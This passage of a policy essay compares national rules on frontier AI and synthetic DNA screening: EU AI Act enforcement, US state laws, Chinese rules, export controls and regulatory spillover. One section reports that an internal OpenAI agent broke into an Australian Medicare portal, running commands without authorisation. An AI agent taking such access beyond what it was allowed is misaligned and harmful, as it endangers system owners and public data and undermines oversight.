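A DNA agreement could therefore include measured results from its first year. An AI agreement could start with declarations of large data centres and advance notice of large training runs, both of which Scher and colleagues suggest as early steps. Neither step would require a government to stop anything, and foreign governments could compare the declarations with satellite images and chip sales.

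A limit on training at those sites would need better evidence than researchers have now. To get it, the United States and China could each fit power meters at one commercial data centre and let the other side's engineers inspect the equipment. They could then stage undeclared training runs to see how many the meters detected. This would take months, cost little compared with the data centres, and reveal far less than opening a military site.

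## What national laws achieve without a treaty

A government can regulate companies under its jurisdiction without waiting for a treaty or a new way to verify compliance with one. By late 2026, the European Union could investigate and fine developers of advanced AI models, and the United States had attached penalties to its rules on buying synthetic DNA. Both measures affect companies in other countries, but neither covers everyone who could cause harm.

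### AI law in Europe, the American states and China

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Its AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). All developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training material. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

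The AI Office has begun by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

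Enforcement of the EU AI Act depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to an open letter summarised by Uuk, the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including how much compute a company used. Power meters, which researchers have tried on single chips, might help with this, and European governments could test them in European data centres without US or Chinese approval.

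Amendments to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier AI come mainly from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's, so two large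 states have aligned their rules without a formal agreement. A narrower Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws in court, so all of these laws could face challenges.

At the federal level, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that hired a lenient auditor, or abandoned the accord after a change of management, would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

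China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and bind companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label content made with AI. These rules give Beijing considerable control over what Chinese users see, but much less over a Chinese model with published weights once someone abroad has downloaded it.

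### Rules on buying and making DNA

The ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* had made screening of synthetic DNA a condition of US federal research money, until Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.

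To qualify, suppliers must check orders of 50 or more letters with software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. The first stage of the 2024 rules would have started at 200 letters, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised. NIST will do its own tests of suppliers and their software, so officials will no longer have to rely on companies' assurances. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

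Privately funded laboratories may still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier, and an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes experts who identified other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, which the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part.

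Congress could extend the duty to everyone. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that a DNA company like his would want regulation because screening costs money and delays orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale.

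The table combines NTI's account of the American policy with the survey of other countries in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Place | Measure | Does it bind? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Only recipients of federal life-science money | In full force from October 2027 |
| Britain | Screening guidance of October 2024 | No | Published |
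| European Union | Proposed biotechnology act | Would bind every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Would bind private companies | Stalled over its rules on modified organisms |
| China | No national screening policy | No | Some large providers screen voluntarily |

The European proposal would go furthest, with audits of providers and fines of up to 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue. It has not passed, and no major economy yet requires every DNA provider on its market to screen.

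### How a law reaches abroad

American developers must comply with the AI Act to sell in Europe. The American DNA policy influences foreign providers through research funding. A provider in Germany or China has no duty to obey it, but American laboratories with federal grants cannot buy from a provider that does not qualify.

How strongly this affects a foreign provider depends on how much of its output American grantees buy. Suppose the provider earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and full compliance would cost 3 of those cents. If American grantees buy 30 percent of its output, they account for 6 cents of the profit, so complying is worthwhile. If they buy 10 percent, they account for only 2 cents, and the provider would earn more by giving them up.

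Mehta and Hopkins are optimistic about this kind of influence. They estimate that American buyers make about 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Foreign suppliers would have to comply to reach those buyers, so Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. They made this prediction before the November policy appeared, and it assumes that a provider that starts screening orders from American customers will also screen orders from others. NTI notes that the policy does not require this, and many of the American purchases in the estimate come from pharmaceutical companies that may have no federal grant.

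Export controls can stop a foreign company from obtaining something even if it sells nothing to the country that imposed them. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. It also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which allows it to control what TSMC makes for Chinese customers. These controls are one reason Huawei is expected to produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power this year. Smuggling and rented data centres have weakened the controls, and the US government has approved large chip sales to Chinese companies.

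Export controls on chips determine who gets the hardware, but they do not require anyone to use it safely. Governments could attach safety conditions to export licences, as Belfield proposes, and developers that needed the chips would have a strong reason to accept. Current American controls mainly protect a military and commercial lead. Chinese developers have responded by buying from Huawei and finding ways to do more with fewer chips, neither of which makes their models safer.

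### Whether companies apply one country's rules everywhere

The best measurements come from privacy law, which researchers have had longer to study. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months around the start of the EU's data-protection law in 2018. Websites, including those the law did not bind, reduced their connections to outside technology companies, many of which collect data on visitors. However, some of the sites not bound by the law may have been following changes that the technology companies made for everyone, rather than choosing to adopt European standards.

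Frankenreiter (2022) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*. He found that many American online services gave Europeans privacy rights that they did not give Americans. A company can easily show different terms to people in different countries, and it has a reason to if the stricter terms cost it money.

The same distinction helps predict which AI rules will spread. A developer that must label a chatbot's answers can add the labels in Europe and leave them off elsewhere. It cannot so easily limit safety work on the model itself to one region, because it trains a frontier model once and sells access to it around the world. If a European requirement leads a developer to find and fix a dangerous ability, customers everywhere benefit. A filter that blocks dangerous requests falls in between, since a company could apply it only to some users.

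Leading developers have mostly accepted the European rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. Signing is weak evidence that a company changed its behaviour, since several signatories already published safety policies.

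Companies have sometimes responded to strict rules by keeping a product out of the market. When Italy's data-protection authority objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, then returned with new privacy notices and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could interpret images from the EU, saying that regulation there was unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after Americans got them, and blamed the EU's competition rules.

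Most of these disputes concerned privacy or competition rather than catastrophic risk. In two of the three, the company eventually brought the product to Europe, so the threat to withhold it was partly a bargaining position. Withholding a product spares European users any harm from using it themselves, but an attacker elsewhere can still use the same model against a European hospital.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

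Australia found in 2026 that a country could do little about an AI system that a foreign company was still developing. In June, OpenAI assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

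| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal (18 June in California) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
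| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

The agent had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. The damage was therefore slight, but OpenAI did not email the government until 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according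 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Australian criminal law already forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, and it can apply to acts abroad that have effects in Australia. But prosecutors would normally have to prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". A court would have to decide whether the company could be guilty when no employee had chosen the target. In October, the government was still considering whether anyone had broken the law.

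OpenAI also had no clear legal duty to report the breach. Australia's reporting duties fall mainly on the organisation whose data or systems are affected, which in this case did not know about the breach. California, OpenAI's home state, would probably not have required a report either. Under its law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe.

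The Australian parliament could hold a hearing, but it had no practical way to compel a witness who stayed in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon. The hearing still produced useful information. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

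Public pressure also seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports Kwon's testimony that the company told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. He credited new real-time monitoring of models during tests. That improvement is voluntary, and OpenAI could relax it once politicians lose interest.

On 18 September, officials told the responsible minister that the breach had no regulatory implications. The government has since considered making companies report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI supports, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could require any company that sells AI services in Australia to report a breach of Australian systems within days, with fines for failing to do so. OpenAI would have a reason to comply because it would not want to lose its Australian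 customers. The law would not let Australian officials inspect a training run in the United States, and it would give them little power over a developer with no Australian business. It also would not have prevented the nine-day delay between OpenAI's email and the call to the prime minister's office.

A smaller country may also have to weigh American displeasure. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington has already criticised Australia's technology rules, including its ban on social media for children under 16. The Australian government also wants American AI companies to invest in the country. An incident-reporting agreement with the United States could have eased this problem, but it would have helped in June only if American law had already required OpenAI to inform the US government.

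### Whether strict rules drive production away

The Australian case shows why many people doubt that national law is enough. Another objection is that strict national law defeats its own purpose because companies move to countries with looser rules and continue the dangerous work there. Berman similarly worries that customers will order DNA from abroad. Advocates of national action reply that others copy the standards large markets set. Berman herself points to pharmaceuticals and banking supervision, where rules first adopted by influential states became normal practice worldwide.

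There is little sign that regulation is driving AI companies away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have remained in California under its new law, and most of the big American developers have accepted Europe's code. This is only weak evidence that regulation doesn't drive companies away, because California's duties are light and Europe had little frontier training to lose. America's growing share of the world's AI compute is consistent with companies favoring looser rules, since American federal rules are looser than European ones, but cheap capital and established companies explain much of the growth.

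When a law regulates what is sold in a market, a company can escape it only by giving up the customers there. The AI Act applies to models on the European market, so a developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply in order to sell in Paris. Relocation is a bigger problem for rules on production itself, such as a national limit on training, which a developer could avoid by building its next data centre elsewhere.

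Rules on sales have a different weakness, because some dangerous models never reach the market. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, and the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company offers in the EU. The Commission wants a global agreement in addition to its own law. Uuk reports that the Commission has renewed its push for one since the American elections in November. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argues that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international.

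Other governments are also less certain to copy Europe's AI law than they were to copy its privacy law. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, wrote that the EU's influence on global regulation had come into doubt as even its officials lost enthusiasm for the AI Act. The delays since then support her view. American pressure may discourage enforcement too. According to Soares, after the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences.

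The argument that large markets spread their rules abroad is partly right for DNA synthesis. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major Chinese providers, take part in the industry's screening consortium although Chinese law does not require screening. Mehta and Hopkins expect access to American customers to draw in other providers. But neither the Chinese nor the Indian government has copied the American rules. Standards have spread more readily to some exporters than to governments, so providers that sell mainly at home are left out.

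*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of more than 700 known DNA providers, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it. In many poorer countries, screening is missing because no government has taken up the subject, rather than because companies moved there to escape stricter rules. No study seems to have measured how many orders move abroad when a country tightens its rules.

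Even without relocation, an attacker can look for providers that remain unregulated. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose that 80 percent screen, 90 percent of those would catch a particular order, and an attacker chooses providers at random. A single order would then have a 72 percent chance of being stopped, but an attacker who tried three providers would have a 63 percent chance of getting the order filled by at least one.

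That calculation assumes that attempts carry no risk, but each refusal could lead to a report to the police. Monrad and his colleagues also want policies to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through. Wider national laws would therefore deter some attackers, though not the most patient, well before every provider screened its orders.

American policy towards China could weaken the influence that Mehta and Hopkins are counting on. The government is due to publish a first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, as part of limits on federal purchasing from Chinese firms, according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The Treasury has also proposed banning certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology. These measures address military concerns, not screening. But a Chinese DNA provider that could not sell to American laboratories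 even if it met American screening rules would have no commercial reason to meet them.
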